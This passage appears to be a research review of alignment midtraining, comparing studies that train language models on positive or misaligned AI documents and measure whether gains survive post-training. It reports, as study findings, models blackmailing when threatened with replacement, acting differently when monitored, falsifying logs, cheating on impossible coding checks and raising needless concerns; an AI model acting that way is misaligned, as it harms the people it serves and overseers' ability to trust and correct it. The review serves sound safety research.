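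Replay has limits. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that models trained on specialized data during pretraining kept their advantage over models trained on it later, whatever the share of replay. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* found noticeably less forgetting at the same share of replay when the replayed data covered a wider range of facts. A developer who replays only high-quality web pages may preserve a model's general knowledge but still lose its ability in code or a less common language.

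When the original pretraining data is unavailable, a developer has to use a substitute. Replay on Demand did this for Qwen3.5, replaying data from Nemotron, another model family, and found the same trade-off, with more replay reducing forgetting but limiting learning.

No single share of replay is likely to suit every run. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the best mix can change with model size, training budget and the amount of repetition, and that forgetting depends on how the later training is done. Experiments on AI text have mostly followed convention. Baines and colleagues used equal parts of new text and replay, which they called standard practice, and Tice and colleagues used the same proportions for continued pretraining. OpenAI used no replay with its 340 million tokens, yet found no significant difference on science questions or competitive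 programming after extensive reasoning training.

A developer could test the replay share directly by training Tice and colleagues' finished baseline on the same 500 million positive tokens with 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% replay. The four stages would total about 8.7 billion tokens, and post-training would add about 16 billion. At the price Tice and colleagues assume, this would cost roughly $1,600 for one seed. More replay would also dilute the positive text, so the developer would need to measure misalignment alongside capability.

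### Skills that few experiments have tested

Most capability checks in this field use short questions with a single correct answer. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports only one general capability benchmark in its main results, HellaSwag, in which the model chooses a plausible continuation of a passage. The score did not change significantly. This suggests that the midtraining did not harm sentence completion, but it provides little evidence about other capabilities.

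The most important gap in the evidence is performance on long agentic tasks. SWE-Bench partly tests this for Gemini, but the 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak for tests with tools or long chains of actions. Short benchmarks can miss a loss that matters a great deal in such work, because errors accumulate. A half-point fall on a benchmark would normally be dismissed as noise, but if an agent's accuracy per step fell from 99% to 98.5%, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error would fall from about 37% to 22%.

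Upsampling positive documents could also weaken a model's ability to use long context, because the documents are short. Tice and colleagues used midtraining to extend their models' context window from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, and half of the natural data in that stage was long documents. The positive documents average about 740 tokens, so about 22 fit in one training sequence. This probably does little harm when they make up 1% of the training text, but in continued pretraining they make up half, and that half gives the model no practice in connecting distant passages. None of the seven benchmarks tests that ability.

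Some possible losses are specific to positive AI text. An overly uniform corpus can teach a model to raise needless concerns during routine work. The model may also become worse at writing a convincing AI villain, or at predicting how a misaligned system would behave, which safety researchers sometimes need it to do. A developer could test for these effects with ordinary office tasks, fiction prompts and exercises in spotting sabotage, and compare the results with those of a model trained on the same amount of unrelated synthetic text.

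## How much of the effect survives post-training

Post-training changes the model again, so a base model's misalignment rate is not enough to predict how the finished assistant will behave. In three studies that used short questions about AI dilemmas, models trained on positive AI text still did better after post-training than models that weren't. More realistic tests gave conflicting results. OpenAI found no lasting benefit on agentic tasks, while Anthropic and an Oxford-led team found one in scenarios such as those that tempt a model to blackmail someone.

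### Rates and gaps

To judge the text, a developer needs the gap between the assistant's misalignment rate and the rate of an otherwise identical model that never saw the text. The share of the gap that survives post-training is

share = (rate without text − rate with text, after post-training) / (the same difference between the base models)

The share can be low even when the outcome is good. If post-training brings both models to zero, the share is zero because the text turned out to be unnecessary. The share can also be high when both models have become worse.

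### The 6.9-billion-parameter models after fine-tuning

Tice and colleagues post-trained all their models the same way, with two passes over 2.15 million example conversations (about 4 billion tokens in all) followed by preference training on roughly 260,000 pairs of answers. They then repeated the article questions with four system prompts. The table gives the misalignment rates. The base models, in the first row, had no system prompt, but their test questions began with a statement that the model was an AI.

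| System prompt | No added text | Positive text throughout | Misaligned-AI text throughout | Misaligned-AI text in midtraining only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before post-training | 44.7% | 9.2% | 50.8% | 67.2% |
| None | 34.9% | 13.2% | 26.9% | 44.6% |
| "AI assistant" | 41.0% | 12.4% | 26.8% | 46.8% |
| "Helpful AI assistant" | 40.3% | 14.1% | 24.6% | 46.3% |
| "Helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" | 33.5% | 9.3% | 20.9% | 42.3% |

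With the last prompt, the model trained with positive text chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without it. The gap between these two models was 36 points before post-training, and 61% to 81% of it survived, depending on the prompt. The share was highest with the "AI assistant" prompt, which most closely matches the test of the base models.

Telling the models in the prompt that they were AI assistants raised the rate by 6 points for the model without added text, but hardly changed it for the model with positive text or the model trained on filtered data. Self-fulfilling misalignment would predict this, since only the first model had learned about AI systems mainly from ordinary web text. But the same prompt lowered the rates of Llama 2, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, three open models of similar size that also learned from web text, so the pattern is not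 general.

With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, the open models OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 had rates of 7.7% and 13.3%, on either side of the 9%, although neither had any of the added documents. Both were trained on far more data than the models from Tice and colleagues and scored much better on general benchmarks. A developer with a stronger model and more thorough post-training may therefore gain much less on this test than the 25-point gap suggests.

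Post-training made the model trained on extra positive text score slightly worse under most prompts. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their post-training data and the test. The safety examples in the data mainly teach a model to refuse requests for dangerous or toxic material, while the test covers deception, power-seeking and resistance to oversight. They also left out reinforcement learning, which developers of leading models now use heavily, so their results cannot show whether the gap would survive a full modern pipeline.

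Two other effects survived less well. Filtering out text about AI had lowered the base model's rate by 14 points, but after post-training the difference was only 4 points without a system prompt and 6 with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt. Post-training also removed most of the differences between models on the tests of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

### Misaligned text that lowered the misalignment rate

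The model trained throughout on stories of misbehaving AI systems had a higher rate than the baseline, which had no added text, before post-training and a lower rate afterwards. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, its rate after post-training was 21%, 13 points below the baseline. Positive text lowered the rate by 24 points, so the reduction with the negative stories was about half as large. Across all four prompts and both sets of questions, the reduction with the negative stories ranged from 37% to 78% of the reduction with positive text.

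Tice and colleagues propose that early exposure makes bad behaviour easier to target. Preference training might produce this effect because it pushes the model away from the worse of two answers, and a model that already represents deception as a distinct kind of behaviour could learn from fewer pairs of answers.

But this explanation also has to account for why the same kind of text, added late, left the assistant worse than the baseline, at 42% to 43% with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt. Perhaps the model needs long exposure to form a clear concept, or 4 billion tokens of fine-tuning were too few to reverse a strong, recent effect. Chance may also have contributed, though the result held under every prompt.

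### Further training on harmless data

Harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. One proposed explanation, called alignment elasticity, is that models tend to drift back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Tice and colleagues tested this by training their assistants on about 1.86 million more conversations (728 million tokens) of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises.

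After the additional fine-tuning, misalignment rates stayed roughly where post-training had left them, whatever text a model had seen in pretraining. This matters most for the model trained on misaligned text throughout, whose rate post-training without a system prompt had lowered from 51% to 27%. If post-training had only hidden the earlier tendency, the additional fine-tuning should have let some of it return.

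However, this was a mild test. The models had already seen the multiple-choice questions in midtraining, the whole dataset was less than a fifth the size of the original fine-tuning set, and none of it concerned how AI systems behave. The test supports the view that ordinary skills training is fairly safe for these models, but provides little evidence about training that rewards an agent for getting results.

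### The OpenAI experiment with reasoning training

OpenAI tested whether the effect would survive the kind of reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Tomek Korbak and his colleagues there took a model about the size of o4-mini that had finished standard pretraining, and made three versions:

- One trained on 230,000 of the positive documents from Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens.
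- One trained on the same number of documents about misaligned AI systems.
- One went straight to post-training.

The document training included no other data. All three versions then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and question-answering, with rewards for answers that a program could check. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. The three finished models were about equally capable, and each reasoned before it answered or acted.

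On the questions that Tice and colleagues wrote, the model trained with positive documents did best of the three and the one trained with misaligned documents did worst, as expected. But the differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the held-out textbook questions. All three models chose the aligned action much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had, which left less room for a difference.

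Seven chat tests took the models further from the documents. They covered:

- compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models
- deception in conversations taken from real ChatGPT traffic
- concern for people's long-term welfare in difficult trade-offs
- harmful advice and other signs of broad misalignment
- blackmail by a model that is about to be replaced
- removal of safety checks that get in the way of a goal
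- answers to 150 questions about the model's own aims

The model trained on positive documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored about the same on five of the seven tests. The model trained on positive documents behaved better on the blackmail test but worse on the test of concern for welfare.

On every chat test, both models did at least as well as the model with no document training, and they did substantially better on blackmail and concern for welfare. The researchers suggest that the documents may have helped by making AI alignment a more prominent topic for the model, whatever the AI in each document decided to do.

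One set of agentic tests checked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. The other used coding problems with impossible requirements, which a model could pass only by cheating. Of the three models, the one trained with positive documents did best on tests of collusion with other agents and falsified logs, but worst on one that involved checking long documents. The three models' averages over all the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

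On the chat and agentic tests, reinforcement learning made a larger difference than the positive documents did. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during this training, even though the rewards had nothing to do with ethics. But on the multiple-choice questions, the scores of the baseline and the model with positive documents stayed level or fell slightly.

The comparison between the models trained on positive and misaligned documents is the best controlled, because both had the same amount of extra training on the same subject. The baseline had no extra training, so its chat scores could be lower because it lacked documents on that subject or because it lacked the additional stage. With one run for each version, small differences on individual tests could also be due to chance.

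The researchers present the work as an early negative result for one kind of document. They suggest trying other kinds of text, using more of it, and adding it earlier in training. They also warn that such documents might teach a model to recognize when someone is testing it, which would improve its scores without making it safer.

### Anthropic's constitution in a 120-billion-parameter model

*Constitutional Midtraining* (2026), a study led by Desiree Cho, a doctoral student at Oxford, used documents about principles instead of scenarios. The University of Oxford summarizes the work in *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety*.

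The researchers started from the base version of Nemotron-3-Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write documents about 40 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, varying the document type, the kind of AI system and the subject area. The resulting corpus of 394 million tokens contains the same material in two forms, one with an explicit passage of reasoning (258 million tokens) and one without it (137 million). Each model trained on one form, mixed with high-quality general text. A control model trained only on the general text.

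Cho and colleagues tested every model after midtraining, again after supervised fine-tuning, and a third time after further fine-tuning on the GSM8K mathematics problems. They averaged the four models with constitutional text and compared them with the control:

| Test | After midtraining | After fine-tuning | After mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail rate, compared with control | 18.5 points lower | 18.7 points lower | 17.5 points lower |
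| Questions on the constitution's values | Better | Better | Better |
| New questions on AI safety | Better | Better | Better |
| Behaving the same whether or not monitored | Better | No lasting advantage | No lasting advantage |
| Holding a position over two turns of pressure | Better | No lasting advantage | No lasting advantage |
| Resolving conflicts between values | Better | No lasting advantage | No lasting advantage |

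The gap in blackmail rates between models trained with and without constitutional text survived fine-tuning almost completely. But fine-tuning raised the rate in every model, so a developer who looked only at the gap would miss that all of them had become more likely to blackmail.

Cho and colleagues suggest that gains lasted on tests of what the model does by default and faded on tests that required it to resist something in the conversation. Blackmail fits the first group less easily than the safety questions do, because the model also faces pressure from the threat of being replaced. It may differ from the tests in the second group because this pressure comes from the situation, not from a user who argues back.

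On average, the models trained with constitutional text did no worse than the control at any stage on MMLU, ARC Easy, PIQA and GSM8K, the four capability benchmarks where Tice and colleagues saw most of their losses. This makes it less likely that documents about AI behaviour inevitably harm such scores, at least when general text accompanies them.

Cho and colleagues also varied the order of the documents. They measured how closely each value's description resembled those of the other 39, then divided the values into four groups and ranked the groups by average resemblance. Core ethical values came first at 0.632, followed by identity and wellbeing at 0.598, operational safety at 0.588 and honesty at 0.578. Some models were trained on the groups in that order, and others on all four mixed evenly throughout.

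The order made no difference on most tests, and any effects soon disappeared. The reasoning passages also had little lasting effect. Right after midtraining, they made models more likely to pick a compliant but ethically worse option in some conflicts, and more likely to correctly prioritize honesty in others.

The researchers conclude that the presence of constitutional content matters more than its structure. Their test of ordering was fairly weak, though. The four groups had very similar scores, and a value can be fundamental even if its description doesn't resemble the others, as honesty's last-place ranking suggests. A different curriculum, such as plain rules before hard cases, might still matter.

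The study's post-training was also far smaller than that of the largest open models and included neither preference training nor reinforcement learning. No model in the study received the same constitutional content as chat examples, so the results don't show whether midtraining was the best place for that content.

### Four Claude snapshots in reinforcement learning

Anthropic did carry its models through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four snapshots of a model in the class of Claude Haiku, the company's smaller line:

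| Snapshot | Constitution documents | Chat examples that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | General chat and agent tasks, with a little safety data |
| 2 | Yes | The same as snapshot 1 |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality examples of harmless behaviour |
| 4 | Yes | High-quality answers about the model's values and beliefs |

All four models then went through reinforcement learning in environments that reward harmless behaviour. The researchers chose these environments because they were the most likely to reduce misalignment, and so erase any advantage from the documents. Throughout the run, they measured behaviour in the agentic scenarios, knowledge of the constitution and performance in an automated alignment audit.

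Kutasov and colleagues report that the snapshots that started out better aligned kept their lead on all of these measures, for avoiding misconduct and for showing admirable behaviour. They also describe a positive interaction, meaning that the documents and the reinforcement learning together gave a better model than either alone would suggest. In a related run without the documents, the misalignment rate fell only slightly and stopped improving early.

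Only the comparison between the first two snapshots isolates the effect of the documents, because the third and fourth also had better chat examples. No snapshot had those examples without the documents, so the positive interaction between the two is harder to verify than the persistence of the effect. Unlike OpenAI's training, this training was aimed at safety, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

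Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment test, while Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of cases. This is weak evidence that the documents caused the improvement, because Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 trained directly on scenarios resembling the test, and later models combined the documents with better chat data and more varied environments.

Some separation between knowledge and character also remained. The trained models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers cannot explain why reinforcement learning improved recall of the constitution but not the answers to open-ended questions.

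### Compassion for animals after ordinary fine-tuning

The clearest case of an effect wearing off involves compassion for animals, a value that standard safety training hardly touches. *Alignment midtraining for animals* describes a model trained on about 2,500 documents that present this compassion as something helpful, honest AI systems naturally develop. A second model was trained on question-and-answer pairs with a similar message. Both started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant.

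The researchers scored both on 26 questions about animal welfare, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with animals:

| Later fine-tuning | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The first 2,500 examples removed most of the document-trained model's advantage. The rest disappeared between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, when both models' scores rose and the model trained on questions and answers caught up. The comparison doesn't include an assistant trained without animal data, so it doesn't show how much compassion remained from the documents. It was also uneven, because the document-trained model had learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the other from only 0.19 million.

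Another experiment in the paper found a more durable effect. Models trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion towards people than models trained on documents about urban density, and this difference survived later instruction tuning.

The paper suggests that its results conflict with those of Tice and colleagues because it added documents to a finished assistant, while they started from base models. This cannot be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning also greatly reduced compassion in a further experiment that started from the base version of Llama. Reinforcement learning that rewarded general helpfulness did not reduce compassion.

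Baines and colleagues found the reverse in their ship-dispatch experiment, where less of the effect survived reinforcement learning than supervised fine-tuning. They transferred the effect of the charter documents to a finished Gemma 4 model, then trained it on assignments where charter and profit favoured the same crew. After supervised fine-tuning, the model followed the charter 34 points more often than the control when the two conflicted. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of assignments, the difference was 8 points, and both models mostly chose profit.

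This may be because reinforcement learning lets a model learn the easiest rule that earns the reward, and finding the cheapest crew is simpler than applying a charter with several clauses. A version of the model that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheaper crew. In the animal experiment, by contrast, a model could earn the reward for helpfulness without losing its compassion. Whether reinforcement learning preserves a disposition may therefore depend more on what it rewards than on the method itself.

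Fine-tuning on some of the rules a model has learned can also weaken the others. In the second experiment from Baines and colleagues, which used a fictional programming language, models learned eight rules from documents and were then fine-tuned on only four of them. During fine-tuning, the models followed the other four rules less at every model size tested. Developers should not assume that later training is harmless just because it doesn't contradict the documents.

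### Where the studies differ

No two of these teams changed only one thing, so comparing them can rule out some simple explanations but cannot prove the remaining ones.

| Study | Documents | Tokens | General text mixed in | Later training | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Scenarios | 500 million to 5.5 billion | Yes | Fine-tuning and preference training, with safety examples about misuse | Gains on two-option questions |
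| OpenAI | Scenarios | 340 million | No | Reasoning training without safety examples | Gains on two-option questions, but not on agentic tests |
| Cho and colleagues | Constitution | 137 or 258 million | Yes | Fine-tuning, then mathematics | Gains on questions and blackmail, but not under pressure |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Constitution | Not given for this run | Not given | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Gains on all measures, including agentic scenarios |
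| *Alignment midtraining for animals* | AI systems that care about animals | 5 million | None reported | Ordinary fine-tuning | Little of the advantage over question-and-answer data |

The amount of text alone cannot explain why OpenAI's effect was so limited. Cho and colleagues used fewer tokens and still saw a lasting effect on blackmail. Leaving out the reasoning passages in their study also cut the number of tokens nearly in half, and this made no lasting difference. Scenario documents may still be needed in larger amounts than constitution documents, or OpenAI's longer reasoning training may have needed more text to counter it.

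The animal documents probably contained more tokens than the later training, so the ratio between them does not explain why the advantage faded either. The documents totaled 5.12 million tokens. To match that, the 5,000 later examples would have had to average more than 1,000 tokens, much longer than a typical instruction and answer.

Replay, which means mixing general text in with the documents, fits the pattern better. Tice and colleagues and Cho and colleagues used it and saw lasting effects, while OpenAI and the animal study did not and saw weaker ones. General text might stop the model from treating the documents as a separate genre unrelated to its other work. But replay is not enough by itself, because Baines and colleagues used equal parts charter text and replay, and their effect still shrank under reinforcement learning. OpenAI's model also kept its advantage on the original questions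 without replay, so it had not forgotten the documents. A second OpenAI run with half general text would directly test whether replay makes the effect last.

### Principles and the examples that follow

In realistic scenarios, the constitution documents in the two studies worked better than OpenAI's documents about particular dilemmas. A principle such as honesty can apply to situations that no document describes, but a model that has learned how an AI behaves in 2,671 scenarios may not recognize a different one. Li and colleagues also found that explaining the values behind rules helped more than only stating the rules.

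Even so, some transfer can occur without stated principles. OpenAI's scenario documents improved behaviour on blackmail, and Anthropic's 14 million tokens of stories improved behaviour on several honeypots after ordinary chat training. The charter experiments also show that stated principles do not guarantee a durable effect. No published experiment has given the same model equal amounts of scenarios and principles, followed by the same post-training, so comparing the studies cannot separate the effect of the documents' content from the effects of other differences between the studies.

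Another likely explanation for the different results is whether the model was later trained on examples of good behaviour. OpenAI left out safety training, while Anthropic followed its documents with chat examples and reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues think that principles and demonstrations work best together. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, from Google DeepMind, reports something similar for Gemini. Midtraining improved scores on most of the alignment tests and often added to the gains from chat training.

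The comparison does rule out a strict version of this idea, in which the effect lasts only if later examples demonstrate the specific behaviour the test measures. Fine-tuning made the models from Cho and colleagues more likely to blackmail, yet the gap remained. Tice and colleagues' safety examples were about misuse, and their gap remained too. A weaker version is still possible, in which the documents need some later training that gives the assistant a generally good character for them to build on.

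### Questions, blackmail and cheating at code

The type of test matters, because the same models got different results on different tests. Cho and colleagues' models kept their advantage on blackmail but lost it under two turns of pressure. OpenAI's model kept its advantage on two-option questions but lost it on agentic tasks. The amount of text, the replay and the later training were the same within each study, so none of these alone can explain the differences.

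How much of the effect survives depends partly on how similar the test is to the documents. All three studies that used questions about AI dilemmas found lasting gains on them, and in OpenAI's study the gains shrank as the tests became less similar. But the effect can also extend to realistic situations. Cho and colleagues and Anthropic both found lasting gains on a blackmail scenario, even though the constitution documents did not target it. On a version of the same scenario, OpenAI's positive documents also led to better behaviour than its misaligned ones.

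The kind of misbehaviour a test measures may matter as much as how realistic the test is. Blackmail has little to do with solving mathematics problems, so reasoning training gives the model no particular reason to learn it. Cheating on an impossible coding task is much closer to what that training rewards, since the model earns its reward by passing an automatic check. If post-training directly reinforces a behaviour, it may override an expectation the model learned from documents. This would fit both OpenAI's results and the dispatch experiments, but nobody has tested it by taking one model trained on positive AI text and post-training it with several kinds of reward.

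The dispatch experiments partly parallel the loss of resistance under pressure. The charter model kept choosing the charter's crew as it became more expensive, as long as all the model's later examples were ambiguous. After Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of them with examples that favoured profit, the model gave up the charter much more readily as the price rose.

### Whether the topic alone is enough

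Positive AI text might help only because any serious discussion of AI alignment makes later training more effective, whether or not the AI in the text behaves well. Two results suggest this. OpenAI's misaligned documents improved some chat scores, and when Tice and colleagues used misaligned text throughout pretraining, the resulting assistant was better than one trained without added text.

The decisions in the documents also influence at least some of the model's later choices, so the salience of the topic cannot be the whole explanation. On the two-option questions in both studies, models trained on the positive documents did better than models trained on the misaligned ones, even after post-training. When Tice and colleagues added misaligned text late, it made the assistant worse, although it covered the same topic.

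The constitution studies cannot test this possibility, because neither included documents with the opposite message. Cho and colleagues' control was trained only on general text, and Anthropic's first snapshot was trained on no synthetic documents. Some of the 18-point fall in blackmail could therefore have occurred because the model had learned a lot about AI safety from its training documents and recognized the scenario as a safety test.

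Two more versions of the 120-billion-parameter model would help separate these effects. One would train on documents that discuss the same 40 values and dilemmas in equal detail but never describe what the AI did. The other would train on documents in which the AI understands the values and acts against them. If the first version blackmailed as rarely as the models with constitutional text, the topic would account for most of the reduction in blackmail. The second would show whether a bad example in midtraining still does harm at that size, as it did in the 6.9-billion-parameter models.
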